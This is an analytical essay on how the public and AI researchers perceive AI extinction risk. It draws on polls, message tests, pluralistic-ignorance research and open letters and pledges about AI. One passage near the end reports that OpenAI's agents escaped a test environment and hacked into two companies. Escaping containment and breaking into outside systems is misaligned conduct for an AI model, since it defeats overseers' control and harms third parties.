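In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two.

The same figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and gave AI priority. That is roughly a third of the 6% who gave AI priority, so most people who care strongly about AI as a political issue probably have other reasons, such as jobs.

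The poll doesn't fully support Jain's headline that these voters "don't care". Someone may leave AI out because they think politicians can do nothing about it, or because they can't afford this month's rent. They may also have said "likely" without really believing it. In each case, though, a candidate who talks only about extinction would gain few votes.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) drew on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

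When people rate concerns about AI one at a time, they can rate nearly all of them as worrying. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports an October 2025 study in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns from 0 to 4. Every concern except the possible suffering of AI itself scored above 2, or "somewhat concerned". Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control scored highest. Handing over more and more control to AI came seventh and extinction was outside the top eight, but the concerns below the top three scored so similarly that their order means little.

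### The message test

Trippenbach and colleagues also wanted to know which worries would persuade people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans a set of short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest.

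This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly, but it measures only how messages compare with each other. One theme would have come last whether all eighteen messages had made people eager to sign a petition or none had. The test shows that existential risk was less compelling than the alternatives, but not whether it moved anyone, and nobody checked whether respondents went on to do anything.

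Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. In the mental health theme, one message, about a chatbot therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the whole theme's average. Without it, the average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. A badly written message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way. The researchers call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

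Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three findings from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that these mechanisms apply to AI. Several of them work for groups that want to build public pressure over AI, so they had a practical reason to find a message that works, but no obvious reason to want the extinction message to do worse. They believe in the danger themselves, and hope that rules prompted by everyday harms will also help prevent a catastrophe.

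Their data on Google searches show a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed rare, and the summit at Bletchley Park that November barely affected them. Searches about suicides linked to AI were far more common after news coverage of individual deaths, and interest in AI regulation rose with them in August 2025.

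An average can also hide strong responses from a small group. The researchers note that warnings of mortal danger did move the people who now work on AI safety, and suggest that these people are unusual. A campaign that needs millions of votes should probably talk about jobs and children, but talking about extinction might still be a way to recruit a few thousand committed volunteers.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

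If people have only a fixed amount of worry about AI, headlines about extinction should make them care less about bias or lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this idea, which bears on the distraction argument from the first section. The university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

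The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe without reducing their worry about present problems, which remained much stronger. This fits the message test, where people also preferred the message about jobs to the one about extinction. However, people in the message test had to choose between messages, while the Zurich participants were free to worry about everything.

Participants in the experiments read only a few headlines, so the results can't rule out that a year of news dominated by extinction would gradually make people forget other dangers. The experiments do show that a person can start worrying about extinction without giving up their other worries. Campaigners against biased software therefore have less reason to treat warnings about extinction as a threat, at least as far as public opinion is concerned.

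### What AI researchers say

The most quoted survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, when AI Impacts, a group that focuses on existential risk, questioned 2,778 people who had contributed to major AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved enormously since then and respondents might give quite different answers today.

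The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which about 3% named existential risk, came out in March 2026, but the responses were collected between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The researchers emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and about 7.6% of them started the questionnaire. The final analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, and 3,718 of them answered the question about their greatest worry. The researchers acknowledge that people interested in these questions may have been more likely to take part.

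These researchers were far more positive about AI than the public. Among the researchers, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks and 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 57% and 28% of the public in a 2023 British government survey. But when picking harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

Other surveys suggest that optimism and worry often go together. O'Donovan and colleagues describe one by Bao and others, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in the technology, compared with 21% of the public. In a smaller survey of 475 members of the field's main association, 76% thought that enlarging current systems alone was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. That opinion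 also dates from an earlier stage of the technology. In the more recent survey that Sandle reported in 2026, more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI.

### Naming a worry and estimating a probability

O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", while AI Impacts asked a closed one, describing a specific catastrophe and asking how probable it was. People may not name a catastrophe as their main worry but still think it possible. An airline pilot, for example, might say that fatigue or the schedule worries them most, but will give a number above zero when asked for the chance that they will die in a crash.

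Suppose 100 researchers all give extinction a 5% chance and all think it nearly certain that criminals will use AI for fraud. If each of them names fraud as the greatest worry, the closed question gives a median of 5% for extinction, and nobody mentions extinction in response to the open question. Both results are correct, but the first is a probability and the second is a share of people, so it makes no sense to subtract one from the other or to treat 3% as a correction to 5%.

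O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally to the closed question, arguing that it treats researchers as forecasters with special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Someone who has never thought about extinction will still enter a number if a form requires one, and 5% is a convenient way to say that they think it unlikely but don't really know.

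The open question has its own bias, towards whatever comes to mind first. In the summer of 2024 that was often misinformation or misuse, which researchers had seen in the news. The results also depend on how the answers are sorted. Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, writes that it involved subjective judgement and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because more people wrote about controlling or aligning future AI, which the survey team put in a separate category.

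Answers also varied with expectations about the technology. About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

This is still a little odd, because a 5% chance of everyone dying would be far worse than a certainty of more fraud. We might expect a researcher who fully believed that estimate to put extinction first. Perhaps many researchers don't hold their estimates very firmly, or perhaps people seldom rank their worries by multiplying harm by probability. Surveyors could find out more by asking the same researchers both questions, in random order, and asking those who gave a high number but named another worry to explain why.

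### Looking for hidden opinions

Polls may undercount people who fear extinction from AI if some are too embarrassed to admit it. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, while most of the surveys that Roser compared let people answer online without an interviewer. Embarrassment should therefore lower Quinnipiac's count more, yet Quinnipiac found more fear of extinction than the online polls did. This suggests that ordinary Americans are not very ashamed of the fear, though the evidence is weak because the polls worded their questions differently. A proper test would ask some people the same question by telephone and others online.

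Online polls can give badly distorted results when their respondents have volunteered for a panel, so Roser left out all such polls, including YouGov's. In one poll of this kind, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked people it had recruited at random.

Careless answers distort survey results most when an opinion is rare. If a tenth of respondents click yes or no at random, an opinion that 3% of people hold will appear to have nearly 8% support, while one that 40% hold will appear to have 41%. Carelessness could therefore greatly inflate the measured support for a fringe belief, but it is unlikely to explain most of the fear of extinction that YouGov found.

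Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which could have raised the share of researchers who agreed that AGI is inevitable. Pollsters can check for this by giving half of the sample the opposite statement. If 51% of one half agree that AGI is inevitable and well over 49% of the other half agree that it is avoidable, some people are probably agreeing with whichever statement they were given.

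Respondents also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by Second Raven, describes a test with 500 American adults in October 2025. Half agreed that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks", and 20% disagreed. An automated interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Among people who had considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

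Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they had in mind. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who already dislikes AI may be quicker to think of its effects on society. Still, a person picturing a chatbot that helps with emails is answering a different question from someone picturing mass unemployment. A question about extinction can have the same problem if one respondent imagines a film and another imagines a paper on AI control.

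When people distrust a promise of anonymity, researchers can use a list experiment, which hides each person's answer to a sensitive question even from the researchers. They split people at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think my company's work could lead to human extinction." Everybody reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 2.1 on average and the second with 2.4, the 0.3 difference means that about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 20% say so when asked directly, then about 10% are hiding their opinion.

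This method is less precise than asking directly. With 500 people in each group, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about 3 points. The method also doesn't protect anyone who agrees with all five statements, so researchers have to pick harmless statements that few people would accept together.

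Pew, Quinnipiac, YouGov and O'Donovan and colleagues all asked about AI directly. That probably works well enough for the general public, who have little to lose by admitting that AI frightens them, but less well for lab employees, who have careers and equity at stake. Surveys of AI researchers also reach few lab employees. Among O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest included civil servants and employees of ordinary companies. A list experiment would be most useful inside the labs, but a lab may have too few safety researchers for a precise result, and its managers would have to allow it.

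## Do people misjudge how many others share their worry?

A poll can show that half of a country fears extinction from AI, but not whether those people know how many others share their fear. The spiral of silence depends on how many people they think agree with them, whether or not they are right. Researchers have found that most people greatly underestimate public concern about climate change. There is much less evidence on AI, and some of it suggests the opposite.

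### Comparing guesses with the true share

Pluralistic ignorance is a shared error in which most members of a group misjudge what most members think. The psychologist Floyd Allport described it in the 1920s. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) recounts how his student Daniel Katz surveyed white members of American college fraternities. Most had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out. Those in favour of admitting them thought they were outnumbered.

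Researchers measure pluralistic ignorance by asking people for their own view and for an estimate of how many others hold it, then comparing the average estimate with the true share. If 60% of an office wants to move to a new building and the average guess is 35%, the gap is 25 percentage points. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, so a few bad guesses don't create a gap.

The classic case is Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's 1993 study, which compared how comfortable students were with alcohol to how comfortable they thought their peers were. Students consistently overestimated their peers' comfort. According to *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), this false impression helped sustain a drinking culture despite widespread private unease.

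People often make such errors because the most visible members of a group are unusual. At Vassar College around 1970, students overestimated how liberal their fellow students were, apparently because the most liberal students and teachers were also the loudest. Prison guards have made a similar mistake about each other, because hardliners tended to appoint themselves spokesmen. People can also be slow to notice that others have changed their minds. After the civil rights movement, many white Americans who no longer supported segregation thought most other white people still did.

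### The gap on climate change

In spring 2021, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 American adults to estimate public opinion on climate change (*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, 2022). They took the actual figures from national polls by Yale researchers that same year.

| Opinion | True share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
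| Supports a carbon tax that pays for cuts in other taxes | 67% | 37% |
| Supports solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Supports a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Depending on the question, between 79% and 88% of people guessed too low. Residents of every state underestimated support for the policies by at least 20 points on average. Education made almost no difference. People with doctorates were off by 27 points, and those who had completed twelve years of school without a diploma were off by 28. People were no better at judging opinion in their own state.

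The Yale polls described the policies in flattering terms. Their question about the Green New Deal said the policy would create jobs and strengthen the economy but didn't mention the cost. Sparkman and colleagues used the same descriptions, and argue that flattering wording should have raised the guesses as well as the measured support. This is only partly convincing, because someone may like a policy as a pollster describes it but think of angry arguments on television when guessing what everyone else would say.

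Andre and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, report that 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight climate change. On average, people thought only 43% would. The gap was about 44 points in Guinea and 12 in Thailand.

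People can say yes to such a question without paying anything. Respondents may instead have guessed how many people would actually pay, so their guesses could be more realistic than the "true" share. Answers about AI can have the same problem. KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* describes an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. In it, 60% said they used AI tools, but students may not have reported their own use accurately.

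The gaps were smaller in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), which asked 3,653 people in 11 countries about a belief instead of a sacrifice. Participants estimated what share of their fellow citizens thought human activity was mainly or partly responsible for climate change. The gap was largest in Brazil, where the average guess was 67% and the true figure was 88%, and smallest in Indonesia, where the average guess was 64% and the true figure was 71%. In all 11 countries, the average guess still put believers in the majority. That error would give believers little reason to feel outnumbered, unlike the error of the Americans in the earlier study, who thought a majority was a minority.

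### How people guess percentages

People tend to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones, whatever the subject, perhaps because they stay close to the middle of the scale when they are unsure. This general tendency may explain part of the gap between estimated and actual opinion on climate change.

If every guess fell halfway between the true share and 50%, people would guess 65% when the true share was 80%, and 35% when it was 20%. By this rule, people would guess 69% in Brazil and about 61% in Indonesia, close to what Geiger and colleagues found.

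The survey question may have strengthened people's habit of overestimating small groups and underestimating large ones. Participants had to divide 100% among five answers, and someone with no idea might give 20% to each. In China, 23% of people thought humans were mainly responsible for climate change and 64% thought they were partly responsible. Participants there overestimated the smaller group by 17 points and underestimated the larger one by 29. In all 11 countries, people also overestimated the tiny share who thought the climate was not changing at all. Leaning towards 20% for each answer would explain why participants guessed too low for China's larger group and too high for people who thought the climate was not changing, but not why those in China put the smaller group at about 40%.

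When people guess a single percentage, uncertainty may pull their guesses towards 50%, but that pull alone can't take a guess about a majority below 50%. If 66% of people support a policy, a guess halfway between that and 50% is still 58%. Americans' average guesses about support for climate policies were all below 45%. Many guessed around 50% or 25%, but far fewer chose 75%, which is just as round and would have been closer to the truth. Something besides uncertainty must have lowered their guesses.

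Sparkman and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Viewers of conservative news gave lower estimates of support for climate policies than other people did, even after the researchers allowed for their politics. People in states with few environmental protests were about 28 points off, compared with 26 points in states with the most. These are correlations, and the difference between states is small. Americans may also have been remembering a time when climate policies were less popular.

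A woman who wrongly thinks that only 40% of people agree with her may keep quiet whether she got that number from television or from a general habit of guessing low. But if she had never thought about the number until a pollster asked, it probably doesn't affect what she says. Researchers could separate the two explanations better by also asking people to guess a neutral share of the same size, such as the proportion of households with a dishwasher.

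### When both sides guess too low

False consensus is the tendency to overestimate how much other people share one's opinions. A group can show both false consensus and pluralistic ignorance, although the two seem contradictory. Suppose that 66% of a town supports a new tram line. Supporters guess that 45% of residents support it, and opponents guess 35%. The town shows false consensus because supporters guess higher than opponents, and pluralistic ignorance because both groups guess far below the true figure.

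Sparkman and colleagues found that very liberal Americans underestimated support for climate action by an average of 22 points, and very conservative Americans by 33. Both errors were large, but the group more likely to support the policies was more accurate.

An average that includes opponents' guesses about how common a view is exaggerates how outnumbered its supporters feel. In Brazil, the whole sample underestimated belief in human-caused climate change by 21 points, but believers underestimated it by only about 15. In Indonesia, believers guessed roughly right. People who fear AI probably also give higher estimates of how common that fear is than people who don't.

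### Telling people the true figure

If false beliefs about what others think keep people quiet, correcting those beliefs should help them speak up. In the best-known success, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men privately supported women's right to work outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The economists told a randomly chosen half the true level of support, and those men were then more likely than the others to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

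*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* cites this experiment, published in 2020, as evidence that revealing people's private beliefs changes behaviour quickly. That conclusion is too broad, because the same approach had a much smaller effect when the topic was climate change.

Geiger and colleagues reminded all their participants of their own guesses, then showed half of them the true figure for their country. Among people who believed in human-caused climate change, those shown the true figure were more willing to express their opinion to strangers by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the margin of uncertainty included no effect. Seeing the true figure did not make people more willing to change how they lived, more supportive of government action or more confident that their country could prevent the harm. It also had no clear effect on how much support for action they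 expected from others.

One possible explanation is that participants ignored the message. To check, the researchers ran a small follow-up in Brazil. People who saw the true figure later guessed about 11 points higher than those who did not, after allowing for their earlier guesses. The message therefore had some effect, but believers who had just read that the figure was 88% still guessed only 73% on average.

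Earlier experiments had been more encouraging. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) describe one in which people became more willing to talk about climate change after learning that others were more concerned than they had thought. But Geiger and colleagues point out that many of these experiments used invented figures, which may have been more impressive than the real ones. They also argue that even a tiny effect could grow if each person who speaks encourages someone else. Their experiment could not test this possibility, because participants answered within minutes of reading the message.

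The Saudi correction may have worked better because it removed the main obstacle. A man who already wanted his wife to be able to work, but feared what other men would think, could act once he learned that they agreed with him. Learning that most Germans accept the science of climate change doesn't make it cheaper to replace a gas boiler. A similar correction may help people speak about AI if they fear disapproval, but it would help less if the obstacle is a contract or a salary.

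Experienced politicians can also change their attitudes when their false beliefs about others are corrected. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) reports an experiment with 534 state legislators, who became less supportive of undemocratic practices after researchers corrected their false beliefs about people in the other party. This does not show that a correct picture of public opinion would make legislators speak about AI.

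### What people guess about opinion on AI

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of the public how many others fear extinction from AI or want governments to slow its development. The closest evidence comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people who study how computers process language. It ran in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The 327 researchers in the main analysis gave their own opinions and predicted how many of their peers would agree.

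Respondents judged opinion on AGI and regulation fairly well. In the survey, 58% said understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for their field, and they correctly expected the question to divide their colleagues. Government regulation of their technology had 41% support, and the average prediction was about right. But individual predictions varied widely, and 31% thought fewer than a fifth of their peers would support regulation. Any of them who favoured regulation would have felt much more isolated than they were.

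The average predictions may have been accurate partly by luck. The same researchers predicted that 47% of their peers would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem, but only 17% did. They predicted that 53% would want more ideas from other disciplines, but 82% did. Michael and colleagues raise the possibility that people guess about half for almost everything, which would make them right whenever opinion happens to be evenly split, as it was on AGI. The respondents who were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors on average.

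In a smaller survey, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) questioned about 125 people who work on AI alignment, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but respondents thought their peers did. They also wrongly expected their peers to consider work on AI safety incompatible with making AI more capable.

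These alignment researchers overestimated how alarmed or uncompromising their peers were. Students at Vassar made a similar mistake when they took the most outspoken liberals as typical. In a community devoted to preventing disaster, the people who expect it soonest may attract the most attention, so someone with a calmer view could wrongly think that few others share it.

However, almost all of the respondents came through a post on LessWrong, so they may not represent the field. If they were less worried than other alignment researchers, their guesses about the field could have been right and the "true" figures wrong. A similar dispute arose over a companion survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, someone with data from larger samples argued that the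 most involved members cared much more about the long-term future than less involved members. A survey's result, and therefore the apparent error in people's guesses, would depend on how many people from each group took part.

*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) found, in an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments, that people outside the field consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI. This made them less willing to use it themselves. People who underestimate how much others like AI might also overestimate how many worry about it, the opposite of what the climate research might suggest. But people can like AI and still fear it, so these results don't show what they would guess about how many others fear extinction.

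Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports that people expected others to use AI tools for communication more than they would themselves. Someone who sees AI being used widely might conclude that hardly anyone is worried about it, even if many of its users are.

Surveys of officials offer little help because they have mostly measured officials' own opinions. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* found majority support for government oversight in 2022 and 2023. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57% of congressional aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules. Neither result shows whether officials know what their colleagues or voters think. They may not, since Sparkman and colleagues cite a study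 in which many congressional staff underestimated local support for limits on carbon pollution.

### From climate change to AI

The climate findings make it plausible that people misjudge opinion on AI, but they don't show how badly or in which direction. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025), which is a little closer to the subject of extinction, found that Americans underestimate how much others care about the people who will live after them.

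How well people guess others' views on AI depends a lot on which opinion they are guessing. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If guesses fell halfway between the true share and 50%, people would guess about 62% and still recognise the concern as a majority view. If guesses were 30 points too low, as on the carbon tax, people would guess 43% and wrongly think that worried people were a minority.

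In The Argument's poll, only 27% of respondents agreed that extinction is likely. If people estimated that figure the way they usually estimate such figures, they would guess too high, at about 39%. Those who hold this view are a minority, and telling them the true figure might discourage them. A campaign to correct false beliefs about public opinion would first have to find out how much support people think each claim has, and then accept that some corrections might not help its cause.

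The partisan split over AI is also newer than the one over climate change, which American parties have argued about for decades, and people may not yet have a strong impression of which side is winning. But concern about AI rose sharply in 2023, and anyone whose impression dates from before then could be underestimating it.

Surveys about climate change are a poor guide to opinion inside AI labs, because lab employees know many of the people whose opinions they are guessing. An anonymous staff survey could compare the share of employees who favour an international agreement to slow AI with the average guess of that share. If the published results showed that most employees had guessed far too low, some of them might start talking. But an employee can guess correctly that most colleagues agree with her and still expect trouble from the few who decide on promotions.

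## What does a public statement or pledge change?

The climate researchers had to run a survey and publish the result before they could tell people how many others shared their view. An open letter can also show people how many others agree, because every reader can see who has signed. Signing may also make people stick to their opinion, and a long list of names may encourage others who didn't want to sign alone. It is harder to tell whether open letters change what governments and companies do, and supporters of the letters often claim more than anyone has shown.

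### Sticking to a written opinion

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) tested whether writing down an opinion helps people resist pressure to abandon it. The study adapted Asch's experiment on line lengths for 101 psychology students at New York University. Each student made 36 judgments, and on 24 of them the other participants all appeared to give the same wrong answer. Some students sat facing actors who posed as the other participants. The rest sat behind partitions and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel.

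Before learning what the others thought, some students wrote their own answer on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, and some wrote it on a sheet that they signed and handed in. The table shows how many times out of 24, on average, students went along with the wrong answer.

| | Face to face | Behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing down | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet | 1.7 | 1.4 |
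| Wrote on a signed sheet | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Writing an answer down made a large difference, but signing it added nothing measurable. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students treated even the unsigned sheet as a public record. The effect was weaker when students wrote on a pad and erased each answer afterwards. Each group in the table had only 11 to 13 students, too few to establish how much a signature matters.

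These students wrote down their answers before they heard anyone else's. Most people sign an open letter after seeing who else has, so they may be committing themselves to an opinion they partly took from earlier signers.

In another version, the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest mistakes. Students behind partitions then went along with the wrong answer an average of 12.5 times, compared with 5.9 without the prize, even though copying a mistake could only hurt their group. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obligated to the others. AI labs are more like these groups than like a row of strangers, since colleagues share a mission and often own equity in the company.

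Later research has looked at promises to act. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) write that people who have pledged part of their income to charity are more likely to donate when they get the chance. They are probably more generous to begin with, so a fair test has to ask people chosen at random to pledge. Baca-Motes and colleagues (2012) ran a hotel experiment in which guests who promised at check-in to reuse their towels, and wore a pin to show it, reused 25% more of them. But Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment and Behavior Change*, describe the results of environmental pledges as mixed.

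*Committed Dishonesty*, which pools earlier experiments, found that people were slightly more honest after committing to a norm, for example by signing an oath, but slightly less honest when they felt committed to other people. An engineer who signs a letter about AI risk may feel pressure to be honest about it and, if she is loyal to her team, pressure to be less honest.

No study seems to have tracked whether signers of a letter on AI risk behaved differently afterwards. Signing did not stop Elon Musk from launching an AI company. He registered xAI in March 2023, the same month as the letter he signed calling for a pause, and announced the company that July.

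### What readers learn from the names

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that ceremonies and broadcasts help people coordinate because everyone who sees them knows that others see them too. Some products, such as a new type of computer, are more useful when other people also buy them. Chwe found that companies selling such products paid more per viewer to advertise on the most popular television programmes, where viewers could be confident that many others had seen the advertisement.

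When a whole lab is reading an open letter, the letter can turn a fear that many employees hold privately into common knowledge, which makes the fear easier to bring up. On the day "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, its public list included 533 signers from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Anonymous signers added to the total, but worried colleagues could not learn from them whom to approach.

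Signed statements can also give people a respectable reason for an unpopular opinion. In "Justifying Dissent" (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied liberal Twitter users who opposed the movement to defund the police. They offered these users a tweet linking to an article on evidence that defunding would increase violent crime. One version implied that the user had read the evidence before taking a position, and the other implied that they had seen it only afterwards.

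People were more willing to post the tweet when it implied that they had read the evidence first, and readers judged its author to be less prejudiced. Both versions linked to the same article, so the difference came from what the tweet suggested about the author's motives, not from the article persuading readers. The effect was similar when conservatives expressed opposition to immigration. This kind of excuse can therefore make any stigmatised opinion easier to express, whether or not it is correct.

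The extinction statement of May 2023 probably helped some people in this way, by letting them cite Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the labs instead of their own fears when they mention extinction. One LessWrong user wrote in 2025 that they still constantly pointed to the statement when people online called the risk unserious. That is an anecdote, and nobody appears to have repeated Bursztyn's experiment with opinions on AI.

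### Signing only if others do

A conditional commitment is a promise to sign, speak or act only if enough others do. Imagine 100 researchers who all privately agree with a statement but differ in how much company they want:

- 10 will sign if the list has at least 10 names.
- 20 will sign if it has at least 25.
- 30 will sign if it has at least 50.
- 40 will sign if it has at least 150.

An ordinary public letter starts with no signatures, which can discourage people from signing. An organiser could instead collect signatures in secret and publish them only once a set number of people have signed, though the result would depend on the number chosen.

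| Signatures needed (N) | People willing to sign | Names published |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 150 | 100 | 0 |

If N is too low, the organiser publishes a short list that more cautious people won't join, but if it is too high, no names appear even though everyone agrees. The organiser could avoid guessing N by asking each person for their own minimum and publishing the longest list that satisfies everyone on it. In this example, that list has 60 names.

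People would have to trust the organiser to keep the names private, because a manager who obtained an unpublished list of 40 dissenters could do them a lot of damage. If the organiser announces that an attempt failed, people could be discouraged, since they may conclude that hardly anyone agrees with them. Someone who expects the attempt to fail might sign just to please a friend, and then have their name published in the newspaper if it succeeds.

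Companies could make similar pledges to each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone slowed down. A lab could promise to slow down once every competitor had made the same promise and outsiders could check that they were keeping it. "Pacing the Frontier" called for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" that would help with the checking, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

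Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by racing past one that has stopped. A conditional pledge would fail for a different reason if some company preferred racing even to a slowdown that included everyone.

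*Public Commitment Making as a Structural Solution in Social Dilemmas* (Lokhorst, van Dijk and Staats, 2009) found that even people who generally distrust others were likely to choose a system of public commitments, depending on what they expected in the situation.

### Five statements compared

Five public statements on AI risk differ a good deal in what they asked for and who signed them.

| Statement | Main message | Signers | What followed |
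|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 open letter | Do more research on making AI robust and beneficial | Thousands, including Hawking, Musk, Hinton and LeCun | Musk funded research grants |
| March 2023 pause letter | Stop training the largest models for at least six months | More than 30,000, including Bengio, Russell and Musk | No leading lab paused |
| May 2023 extinction statement | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Hundreds, including Hinton and the heads of three leading labs | Political leaders repeated it, and new safety measures came within months |
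| October 2025 superintelligence statement | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | More than 100,000, including Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon | The US government did not adopt a ban |
| November 2026 MisAnthropic Statement | Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" | More than 1,000, including Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark | Anthropic sold shares to the public the next day |

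A mild request can attract signatures from people who disagree about much else. Yann LeCun signed the 2015 letter, although he considers the chance of an existential catastrophe effectively zero. The two are consistent, because someone can want AI to be reliable without believing it threatens humanity's survival.

The pause letter called for a halt of at least six months, after which labs could have resumed even if they had learned nothing. The 2025 statement called for a halt until certain conditions were met, so signers didn't have to guess how long the problem would take to solve.

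Organisers have also prepared their statements differently. The 2015 letter came with a document on research priorities, which gave signers and funders something specific to work on. LessWrong users who discussed the 2023 extinction statement believed its organisers had spent a long time adjusting the wording to suit prominent signers. One of these users, who had privately circulated the 2025 statement before its release, thought its organisers had secured some major names first, so that the public would see respected signers from the start.

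Few AI lab employees signed the call for a superintelligence ban. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six signers from Anthropic, four from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind, none of them company leaders. The only chief executive it lists is Zhang Peng of the Chinese company z.AI. Nine months later, more than a thousand employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed "Pacing the Frontier".

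The milder wording is one likely reason for the difference. Another is that senior managers signed the 2026 letter, so a junior engineer could sign it without appearing disloyal. It may also have mattered that, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs. These changes happened at about the same time, so the signatures alone can't show which mattered most.

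The Center for AI Safety organised the MisAnthropic Statement, which brought together an even stranger coalition. Tegmark's name appears beside that of Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*). The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that suit it, and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

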